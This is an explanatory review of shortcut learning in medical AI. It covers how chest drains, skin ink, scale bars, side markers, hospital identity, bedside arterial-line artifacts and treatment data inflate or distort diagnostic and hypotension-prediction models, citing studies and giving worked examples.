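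In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues ran CheXNet on these films and found that it performed better on larger collapses, with an AUROC of 0.722 for the smallest and 0.818 for the largest. They then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A model that relies on the lung itself should score well above 0.5 in this comparison, and should do better as the collapse gets larger. Rudolph and colleagues report that CheXNet scored 0.59 for small collapses, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.55 for those above 2 cm. In the opposite comparison, between patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and patients with neither, it scored 0.875.

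This is strong evidence that CheXNet relies on the drain, since a collapse of more than 2 cm is not subtle. Rueckel and colleagues warn that some of the drained negatives may have had a little air left, but air too faint to see should not raise a score based on the lung itself. A more serious limitation is that all the films came from one hospital and showed patients lying down, a position in which a pneumothorax is harder to recognize.

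Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax are also useful because the severity of a collapse cannot explain a high score. In work by Zhao and colleagues, an ordinary model made 40% of its false alarms on films with a drain. If drains had no effect on its scores, the figure would have been about 16%.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues instead compared two of their own networks on the same Munich films. The first had AUROCs of 0.767 for drained cases and 0.601 for undrained ones. The second, for which experts had outlined the collapse in every positive training film, had 0.892 and 0.831. The gap fell from 0.17 to 0.06, so most of the first network's difficulty with undrained patients did not come from the films. However, some narrowing is expected with any better model, because AUROCs have less room to differ as they approach 1.

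Zhao and colleagues found a similar improvement at a hospital in Nagoya, where the AUROC on films without drains rose from 0.701 to 0.898 after the agent trained the model to ignore the drain. The agent also changed other parts of the training, so not all of this gain came from dropping the shortcut. The finished model was worse on drained patients, with a sensitivity of 55% compared with 68% on films without a drain. If drained patients had more obvious collapses, sensitivity should have been higher for them. The training may have overcorrected, teaching the model to give films with drains lower scores, but the result also fits the idea that drains make a collapse harder to see by shrinking it.

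Doctors' readings offer a rough check on whether collapsed lungs without drains are simply too hard to detect on X-rays. Rudolph and colleagues had doctors read 563 films of upright patients without tubes from the Munich emergency department. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for radiology residents together and 0.837 for residents from other specialties. The comparison somewhat favors the doctors because senior radiologists determined the correct answers from the same films, but the collapses were clearly visible to trained readers.

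Other networks have also done well on films without a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every film with a drain, and both had AUROCs above 0.94. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network that reads chest films for many findings, and they included the presence of a drain among their subgroups. The network had an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and its result in every subgroup was non-inferior to its overall result, with a margin of 0.05. A large performance gap between films with and without drains is therefore avoidable, even if it is common in models trained on the public archives.

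The most direct test would be to add or remove a drain in a patient's X-ray without changing the lung. Measuring the size of the collapse is less precise but works with real images, as long as the test set includes drained patients without a pneumothorax. The original NIH study recorded only whether each case had a drain, not how large the collapse was, so it is still unknown how much of its 0.17 gap came from the tube and how much from collapses that were harder to see.

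## Which rulers, ink marks and image labels have misled diagnostic models?

Researchers can add or remove some measurement marks without changing the disease, which is hard to do with a chest drain. A dermatologist can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. If a model's prediction then changes, the ink is almost certainly the reason. Researchers have run such tests on surgical ink and printed scales. There is much less evidence about rulers, the best-known case.

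### The ruler story

The story that a network trained to recognize skin cancer learned to recognize rulers is usually traced to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), a three-page commentary on two letters about skin-lesion classifiers. Later writers cite its remark that a classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. This is plausible, because dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often in photographs of cancers than in photographs of harmless moles. But the abstract describes no experiment, and the remark doesn't establish how large the effect was or how the classifier would have labeled the lesions without the ruler.

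A network can be more likely to answer "malignant" when it detects a ruler and still base most of its answer on the lesion. Retellings often make a stronger claim. For example, Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that a network meant to diagnose skin cancer turned out to be detecting rulers instead.

Some people also retell the ruler case as one about X-rays. There seems to be no documented case of an X-ray model being misled by a ruler or by a calibration marker (an object of known size that lets surgeons correct for magnification). The mistake is easy to make because discussions of X-rays often mention the ruler. The Physics World article, for example, is mainly about letters on X-rays and mentions the ruler alongside chest drains.

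Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) measured something close to the ruler effect in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network for detecting melanoma, on images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers, one at a time, so the network assessed every lesion seven times.

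Without a scale bar, the network detected 87.0% of the melanomas and correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the six bars reduced the share of moles it classified as benign to between 0% and 43.9%. None of the bars significantly changed the share of melanomas it detected.

Only two bars significantly reduced the AUROC, which was 0.953 without a bar and 0.520 with the worst one. So at least two bars caused many false alarms without clearly damaging the network's ability to rank melanomas above moles. They probably raised the scores of melanomas and moles alike, pushing many moles over the fixed alarm threshold. A missing chest drain, by contrast, lowers scores.

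Unlike a dermatologist's ruler, a scale bar built into the instrument appears in every image from that instrument, whether or not the lesion looked worrying. The experiment doesn't explain why the network reacted to scale bars as it did. They may have been more common among the melanomas in its training data, or some may have been of a type that was rare or absent in that data. Counting the bars in the training images would help decide between these explanations.

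### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they cut it out. They mostly mark lesions that they or a colleague found suspicious, so ink in an image can reveal a doctor's opinion. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested the ink's effect on a network that was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images.

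The researchers photographed 130 lesions without ink and then with it. They made a third set by cropping the images by hand to remove the ink and leave mainly the lesion. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
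| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and more than tripled its false alarms, adding 41. The positive predictive value in this sample fell from 0.56 to 0.28. Chance is very unlikely to explain the extra false alarms, though it could easily explain the one extra melanoma the network detected. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's score, also linked the false alarms to the ink.

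The network raised fewer false alarms on cropped images than on the original images without ink, so the ink can't have been the only cause of them. The network may have been reacting to something else around the lesion, or it may work better when the lesion fills more of the picture.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, and that the network learned this association. This would explain why ink raised the scores. Their ink and scale-bar studies have the same trial registration number and the same numbers of moles and melanomas, so they probably used the same lesions. If so, the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

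### Marks on X-rays

The metal token in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is a side marker, a letter L or R that shows the patient's left or right side. It appears white on the film because metal blocks X-rays. Scanners and archive software can also write text into the image, for instance to record that a technician used a portable scanner. This text is called "burned in" because it is part of the picture and stays there even if someone deletes all the other information in the file.

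Other signs come from the patient's care. Staff use portable scanners mainly for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. ECG wires, which connect electrodes on the chest to a heart monitor, appear as thin lines and small discs. Their presence shows that staff decided to monitor the patient. None of the studies below measured the wires' effect separately.

These marks are there for different reasons. Ink and rulers usually appear because someone was worried about a lesion. A side marker belongs on every film, whether or not the patient is ill, so it can predict disease only by identifying the hospital, department or technician. Portable-scanner text can identify the department and also suggest that the patient was too ill to move.

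The kind of artifact a model relies on affects where it will fail. If it relies on a hospital's style of side marker, it may fail at the next hospital, where the markers look different. If it relies on ink, it may work at any hospital where surgeons mark suspicious moles, but it is unreliable for people whose moles no doctor has examined yet. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about portable scanners and chest drains, warning that models relying on common medical practice may do well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

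### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai films, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference came from the patients, because most Mount Sinai films were taken at the bedsides of inpatients, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. Another part came from the labeling software used for Mount Sinai, which counted a film as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

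A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Those separate results were about the same as those of networks trained at just one of the hospitals.

The overall figure is higher because, in about 73% of the pairs that the AUROC compares, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognizing the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked films by the hospital's pneumonia rate alone, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

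In Indiana, the combined network scored 0.815, well below its internal score of 0.931 but above the scores of the networks trained only on data from Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725). Combining the data therefore inflated the internal score without any sign of making the model worse elsewhere. The three Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

The researchers then built five training sets to isolate the effect of unequal pneumonia rates. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

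| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new films from the training hospitals. When they were unequal, its scores rose on films from the training hospitals but fell in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The lower Indiana scores suggest that the shortcut hurt its performance there, although their uncertainty ranges overlap.

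### What the metal token shows

Zech and colleagues' evidence about the metal token comes from a network they trained to recognize the hospital, not from their pneumonia model. That network's heat maps highlighted the side markers. The researchers inferred that a pneumonia model could use the same feature, but they did not add, remove or swap markers to see whether its predictions changed. Mahmood (2021) and Bell and Wang nevertheless say that the pneumonia model had learned to identify the token.

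*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by Zech, offers a little evidence about pneumonia predictions themselves, from a single illustrative film with pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network correctly gave the film a positive result, but the lower edges of the image frame contributed most to its score, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia. Zech suggests that the framing may have revealed the scanner or the type of scan.

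Covering the token would not have hidden which hospital a film came from, because other parts of the image also identify it. The hospital-recognition network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in the machines or in how software compresses the files may be the reason.

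The same problem can occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable films came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed and carried distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images.

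The Physics World article on image labels reports that Paul Yi and colleagues used 40,561 X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands to train three networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. The network trained on the original images had an AUROC of 0.844. The one trained on images with the labels covered scored 0.857, and the one trained on the labels alone scored 0.638. The labels therefore contained some information about whether an X-ray was abnormal.

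A radiologist also examined 500 heat maps and judged that the original network focused on the labels in 89% of them. The covered-label network performed only slightly better, even though the heat maps suggest that the original relied heavily on the labels. Covering the labels in the test images and rerunning the original network would test more directly how much its answers depended on them, because a separately trained network shows only how well a model can do without labels.

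### Hip fractures and the X-ray order

Badgeley, who worked on the pneumonia study, then led a study of whether a network could detect other parts of hospital routine. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Only 779 of the X-rays, about 3%, showed a fracture.

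The model detected fractures from the image alone with an AUROC of 0.78. Models using the same kind of image features identified the scanner almost perfectly (AUROC of 1.00 after rounding) and predicted whether the doctor had marked the order "priority" with an AUROC of 0.79. Hospital information without any image, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fractures better, with an AUROC of 0.89.

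The researchers then checked whether the fracture model depended on such information by comparing all 207 fracture films in the test set with different selections of films without a fracture. The AUROC was 0.77 when they chose the films without a fracture at random, and 0.76 when they matched patients by age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on other patient information, such as weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, no better than chance, when they added the hospital information.

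Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from detecting patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the patient. The scanner mainly identifies where staff took the film, while a priority order suggests that a doctor was already worried. The matching combined many such variables, so it doesn't separate the effect of the doctor's worry from that of the location.

This result doesn't apply to every hip-fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network developed by William Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after full matching. That dataset had fewer variables available for matching, which made the test easier to pass, but a network that scores 0.99 on matched patients must still be detecting something closely tied to the fracture. The weaker model was trained on only 572 fracture films and used image features from a network pretrained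 on everyday photographs. Those features may not have captured thin fracture lines well.

A model's hidden use of patient information can also mislead a doctor who combines its answer with what they already know. If the model gives a high score partly because the patient looks elderly, a doctor who then raises the estimate for age counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treated the image score and the other information as independent. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but AUROC measures only ranking, and double counting can also make a doctor too confident about an individual patient.

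### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so many developers took positive films from one collection and negative films from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach. They took negative films from NIH-CXR14 and used 408 positive films from 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections, however irrelevant, then predicted the label perfectly.

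The resulting networks did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on films from Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks showed a similar drop. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it didn't arise only because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive film and a negative one. A marker typical of the positive films raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the negative films lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a smaller effect. The experiment shows that changing the marker changes the model's diagnosis, evidence that the pneumonia study lacks for its metal token.

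Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Patients in the two collections had been positioned differently, and the networks had apparently learned this difference.

The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network edits images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It learned to make negative films resemble COVID-19 films and the reverse. The edits changed the side markers and image borders, but they also changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease. The COVID-19 classifiers usually gave the edited film the opposite diagnosis. Because the edits altered artifacts and real signs together, the test does not show how much each change contributed.

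The heat maps also highlighted arrows, which appeared only in the collection assembled from papers and websites. Authors typically add arrows to point out findings, so an arrow can reveal a diagnosis already made, whereas a side marker reveals only which collection the film came from. Both were useful shortcuts in this dataset, but a new patient's film would normally have no arrow, and its side marker would carry no information about COVID-19.

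DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on films from a single region, Valencia, but performance again fell sharply on images from the other dataset. The positive films came from several hospitals in the region, while the negative ones came from a single hospital and a different period. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, Janizek, one of its lead researchers, told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very sizable one.

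*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called "detectives", that each check for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-19-positive chest X-rays from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same difference. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts.

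### Current models

Researchers still consider these marks a problem, but there is little direct evidence about current models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists ink, side markers and text among the known shortcuts in medical imaging, but its experiments concern the patient's sex. The 2026 study of MedCLIP by Pedersen and colleagues provides more direct evidence, but it could not separate the effect of a letter "R" on the films from that of scanner noise.

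It is therefore unclear whether ink or a scale bar would mislead a current skin-cancer model. Researchers could easily test this by digitally adding scale bars to any set of images with known diagnoses. If the marks still cause errors, cropping the images may help, as it did in the ink study.

Signs of which hospital took an image are harder to remove because they are spread across the image and people often can't see them. If a developer covers one clue, the model may just learn another, as researchers found with knee X-rays, according to Dartmouth Health. Even with newer network designs, recognizing the hospital will reduce a model's training loss as long as developers combine data from hospitals with very different rates of disease.

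## How do bedside procedures and drugs distort the signals recorded in intensive care?

Routine bedside work also leaves artifacts in the signals that intensive care monitors record around the clock. The best-studied artifacts come from the arterial line, which staff usually place at the wrist. Fluid-filled tubing connects it to a transducer, a sensor that converts pressure into an electrical signal for the bedside monitor. A pressurized bag of salt solution keeps the line from clotting, and staff turn a small tap (a stopcock) to draw blood or open the line to the air.

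During three routine procedures, the transducer briefly measures a pressure other than the patient's blood pressure. *Probabilistic detection of short events, with application to critical care monitoring* (Aleks, Russell and colleagues, 2008) describes how each procedure appears in the signal.

| Procedure | What the transducer senses | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|
| Blood draw | Pressure building toward that of the bag | Climbs gradually, then suddenly returns to normal |
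| Line flush | The pressure of the bag | Jumps to a very high value for a few seconds |
| Zeroing (resetting the sensor against the air) | Atmospheric pressure, which counts as zero | Drops to zero |

These events last anywhere from under 5 seconds to over 100 seconds.

### How a few seconds distort a whole minute

A person can easily spot these events in data with one reading per second. But the records that Aleks and colleagues wanted to use held only one average per minute, which mixes true and false readings. If p is the fraction of the minute affected, then:

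recorded pressure = p × artifact pressure + (1 − p) × true pressure

Suppose a patient's true mean arterial pressure is 80 mmHg and is recorded as a one-minute average. If a nurse zeroes the line for 15 seconds, the recorded value is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 80 = 60 mmHg. That is below the usual limit of 65 mmHg, so the record shows hypotension that never happened. If the nurse instead flushes the line for 10 seconds from a bag at 300 mmHg, the recorded value is (1/6) × 300 + (5/6) × 80, or about 117 mmHg.

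A flush can also hide hypotension. If the true mean is 55 mmHg, a three-second flush at 300 mmHg raises the average for that minute to about 67 mmHg.

A program that discards only impossible readings would keep all these values, because they are plausible blood pressures. A better clue is the gap between the systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) and the diastolic pressure (the low point). The formula applies to both, so an artifact shrinks the gap by the fraction p. If the patient's true pressure is 110 over 65, the 15-second zeroing gives about 83 over 49, and the gap narrows from 45 to 34. The flush gives about 142 over 104, a gap of 38. Heavy bleeding can also narrow the gap, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that the reading is an artifact.

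### Finding the artifacts

Aleks and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that updates its estimates of hidden quantities as each measurement arrives. Here those quantities were the true pressures, the stopcock's position at the end of each minute, and the number of seconds each kind of event took.

Events start and stop within seconds, while the data arrive once a minute. The researchers described each kind of event by the probability that it starts in a given second and the probability that, once started, it continues into the next. From these they calculated the probability of each possible number of affected seconds in a minute, from 0 to 60. They proved that the resulting one-minute model gives these counts exactly the same probabilities as the one-second model does, and it needs far less computation.

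To test the model, researchers obtained over 300 hours of second-by-second recordings from 7 patients in a San Francisco unit that specialized in brain injuries. A physician marked 228 artifacts. The researchers used half of the recordings to estimate how long events last, and averaged the other half into one-minute values for the test.

The model detected 80% of blood draws and flushes with almost no false detections, and 90% at a false-positive rate of 10%. It did less well on zeroing, detecting nearly 70% of events before false detections became too common. A physician who saw only the one-minute averages made fewer false detections but found only about half of the artifacts. The model removed over 90% of false blood pressure alarms while missing fewer than 1% of true ones.

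The sample was small, with seven patients from a single unit, and the test used only half of their data. The inferred pressures are also hard to check because the arterial line is the reference standard, and a second line would needlessly risk infecting the patient. Four physicians on the team examined many hours of the model's estimates and nearly always agreed with them.

Later detectors work on the raw waveform. In *Needles in Needle Stacks*, Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) used signals sampled 125 times per second at a children's hospital in Toronto. A bedside observer noted when staff accessed a line, and the team matched each note to the signal. This gave them about 1,800 arterial-line examples, in which the pressure rises and then falls in the shape of a shark's fin. They trained a neural network to recognize this shape and ignore other disturbances, such as patient movement,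 and then ran it live in the hospital.

The aim was to keep the artifact caused by line access as information rather than delete it. Each access carries a risk of infection, and staff do not always record it, so an automatic count could help a unit reduce unnecessary access.

### Could the artifact reveal that staff are worried?

If a program can count blood draws from the pressure signal, a model that predicts deterioration could learn to count them too. Staff may well draw blood more often from patients who worry them. The shark's fin would then reflect the staff's decision to test as well as the blood draw itself, and the model would receive that information even if the developers had removed every test order from its inputs.

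For example, suppose staff draw blood every hour from patients who are about to deteriorate and every six hours from everyone else. A fin in any given hour is then six times as common in the first group. If 10% of patients are about to deteriorate, seeing a fin raises the probability that a patient is one of them from 10% to 40%, even if nothing about their heartbeat or blood pressure has changed.

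This remains a hypothesis, because Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues showed that line access shows up in the signal but did not test whether a prediction model uses it. Researchers could test this by replacing each fin with ordinary heartbeats from the same patient and checking whether the model's score falls. Deleting the affected seconds would be a poor test, because the gaps would still show when staff had drawn blood.

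Artifacts can also corrupt the label. If a developer counts any minute below 65 mmHg as hypotension, the 15-second zeroing in the example above creates a false case. A model might then learn to predict when nurses zero the line, for instance at the start of a shift.

### When the reading is accurate but the patient is on treatment

A flush hides the true pressure, but a good model can estimate it. Drugs and machines change the body itself, so even an accurate reading no longer shows how the patient would be without treatment, and cleaning the signal cannot recover that information.

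Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, can bring a dangerously low blood pressure back to normal. Intravenous fluids also raise blood pressure, while sedatives, diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) and vasodilators (drugs that widen the vessels) can lower it. A record of blood pressure alone therefore reflects both the illness and the combined effects of several treatments, which may work in opposite directions.

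Oxygen from a ventilator can hide poor lung function in a blood oxygen reading. Suppose two patients both have an arterial oxygen pressure of 90 mmHg. One breathes room air, which is 21% oxygen, and the other needs a ventilator that delivers 60%. Doctors compare such patients by dividing the oxygen pressure by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. This gives about 430 for the first patient, which is normal, and 150 for the second, whose lungs are working badly. A model that receives only the blood oxygen reading cannot distinguish them.

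Light sedation alters the rhythms of the EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity. Deep sedation can produce burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity alternate with nearly flat stretches. Severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest can produce a similar pattern. Without the drug record, a model may mistake a heavily sedated brain for an injured one, or learn that flat stretches are harmless because most of the patients who had them were sedated.

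A single extra number helps a great deal with blood oxygen, but drug doses are harder to use because their effects lag behind. Propofol, a common anesthetic, lowers blood pressure by relaxing the vessels and weakening the heartbeat, and it takes time to pass from the blood to its site of action. Nagaraj, Chindula and Das (2026), in *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse*, cite a half-life of about 1.5 minutes for this step. The estimated drug level at the site of action can therefore indicate a fall in pressure before it begins.

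In a study of surgical patients in Seoul, a model using blood pressure, heart rate, basic patient details and the estimated levels of propofol and remifentanil (an opioid painkiller) predicted hypotension with an AUROC of 0.736. Without the drug levels, the AUROC fell to 0.707. With only the drug levels and patient details, it was 0.631. Adding drug levels to the vital signs therefore improved prediction modestly. Some of that gain may reflect the anesthesiologist's judgment rather than the drugs' effect, since doctors adjust the dose to how frail a patient seems.

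Even with a complete drug record, it can be hard to tell why a patient's blood pressure changed. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) describes a method for estimating how an individual's blood pressure responds to norepinephrine. The paper warns that in routine surgical records, a change in norepinephrine may coincide with a change in the anesthetic, pain from the surgery or a rapid dose of fluid, so the pressure changes for several reasons at once. It suggests flagging such periods or giving the model the documented interventions as extra inputs.

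### Adding treatment data can create another shortcut

In *The Role of Context in the Prediction of Acute Hypotension*, Prasad and Palla (2020) trained models on 4,518 intensive care patients, 2,729 of whom had at least one episode of hypotension. The models predicted hypotension 30 minutes ahead from minute-by-minute values of six vital signs. Adding records of fluids and drugs consistently improved accuracy, but giving a model the treatments does not guarantee that it will use them to interpret the vital signs.

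The researchers then measured how much each input contributed to the best model's predictions. Low blood pressure near the end of the observation period raised the predicted risk, as expected. But the most influential input was whether the patient was receiving fluids at the start of that period, two and a half hours before the prediction's cutoff. Prasad and Palla concluded that the model was picking out patients whom clinicians had already judged to be at risk. Many of the patients it missed had worsening vital signs but had received no fluids.

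The choice of observation periods may also have contributed. The period always began at admission for patients without hypotension, but for patients with hypotension it ended 30 minutes before the episode, so it could begin well into the stay. Staff may not have started fluids, or recorded them, in a patient's first minute on the unit. Fluids at the start of a period could then partly indicate that it came from later in a stay, and therefore from a patient in the hypotension group. Drawing both groups' periods from the same times after admission would help separate the two explanations.

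Some developers instead leave treated patients out. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* (2020) describes an intensive care model whose hypotension group excluded patients who had received vasopressors, rapid fluids or a red cell transfusion in the two hours before their first episode. This makes the remaining episodes easier to interpret. But if developers apply such a rule only to patients with hypotension, any sign of recent treatment in the data will point to the group without hypotension, so the same exclusion has to apply to both groups.

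### Training and testing without the treated segments

The French study *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* (2025) compared models trained and tested with and without two kinds of segment. It used records from 1,017 patients who had non-cardiac surgery and 563 who had cardiac surgery. In the first kind of segment, the patient was already hypotensive at the time of prediction. In the second, staff had intervened in a way that could change the segment's label. For example, a timely drug can prevent the predicted hypotension.

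Removing the interventions from the training data raised the models' area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, by only 0.01 on average. Removing ongoing hypotension from those data made no difference.

The choice of test data mattered much more. In the cardiac patients, whose records the researchers used only for testing, the average score was 0.47 with the interventions and 0.54 without them. Including patients who were already hypotensive raised it from 0.47 to 0.80. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of test data. A developer could therefore make a model look far better, without improving it, by including patients who are already hypotensive in the test data.

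Part of the jump to 0.80 occurs because including ongoing hypotension increases the share of positive segments, and a model that scores patients at random gets an area equal to that share. The higher score does not mean the model is more useful, since an anesthesiologist needs no warning about a low pressure already on the monitor.

The finding about training data conflicts with that of Nagaraj, Chindula and Das. Their model used 30 minutes of data, skipped the next 5 minutes and predicted hypotension in the 10 minutes after that. When they added training windows in which the pressure had already fallen below 65 mmHg during the skipped 5 minutes, the AUROC dropped from 0.736 to 0.613 on a test set without such windows, even though the training set had more than tripled in size.

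The results may differ because of the proportion of positive examples with ongoing hypotension. Adding these windows raised the number of positive training examples from 24,004 to 78,602, so in roughly 70% of them hypotension had already begun before the prediction period. A model can greatly lower its training loss by focusing on those easy cases. The French data may have contained fewer of them, or the models trained on that data may have been better at learning both tasks. Because the two studies also used different models and prediction periods, neither result settles how developers should handle ongoing hypotension in training.

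The French researchers recommend removing interventions from both the training and test data, and ongoing hypotension from the test data. This gives a clearer measure of early warning, but the score then describes only periods without interventions. In the operating room, the monitor will also run during interventions.

To apply the recommendation, developers also need to know when staff intervened, which many archives do not record. Some researchers infer interventions from changes in blood pressure. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2025) assumes an intervention whenever the mean pressure rises from below 70 mmHg by at least 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in 2 minutes. A rule like this can misclassify a response to surgical pain as a drug effect, and it will miss an infusion that raises the pressure slowly.

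### The Hypotension Prediction Index

In the cases so far, the misleading feature came from bedside care. But critics of the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product made by Edwards Lifesciences, say its developers created the shortcut themselves when they selected the data. The index analyzes the shape of the arterial pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning hypotension is more likely. The original 2018 publication reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead.

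Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, based their doubts on how the publication they questioned had selected its examples. Positive examples were taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, when the mean pressure could have any value. Negative examples came from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Any example with a pressure below 75 was therefore positive, although in real surgery a patient's pressure often dips to 72 and recovers.

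Suppose, as an invented example, that pressures before hypotension average 75 mmHg and other pressures average 85, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm that sounds below 75 catches half of the coming episodes and wrongly flags 16% of the other moments, and the AUROC of the pressure alone is 0.76. Removing every negative example below 75 eliminates the false alarms and raises the AUROC to 0.84, though the alarm still catches half of the episodes. Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a similar simulation and got an ROC curve with the same odd shape as the published one, in which the index caught over 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms.

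They also argued that the selection had damaged the index itself. If every training example below 75 is positive, the rest of the pressure wave adds no information in that range, so the model is unlikely to learn much from it. They acknowledged that this argument was speculative because the algorithm is secret. An accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (2022), called for a new validation across the full range of pressures.

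Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Several worked for Edwards, and others had received fees from it. They reanalyzed data from 2,022 patients in nine earlier studies. They repeated the original "backward" method, which starts from episodes of hypotension and looks back, and added a "forward" analysis, which starts from each reading and checks whether hypotension follows. The forward analysis included the pressures between 65 and 75 that the original method had left out of the negatives.

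| Minutes ahead | Index, backward | Index, forward | Mean pressure alone, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The AUROC fell only slightly in the forward analysis, so the original selection did not account for most of the index's apparent accuracy. But mean pressure, which every such monitor already displays, performed as well as the index.

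Davies and colleagues deny that the index learned to treat every mean pressure below 75 mmHg as a sign of hypotension. They report that the index can range from 7 to 98 when the mean pressure is exactly 75, and that the mean pressure is not a direct input. They also found that the mean pressure accounts for 77% of the variation in the index, which leaves room for other information. However, the range at 75 does not show how the index behaves below 75, where the critics located the problem. And if the remaining 23% of the variation helped much with prediction, the index should have outperformed the mean pressure.

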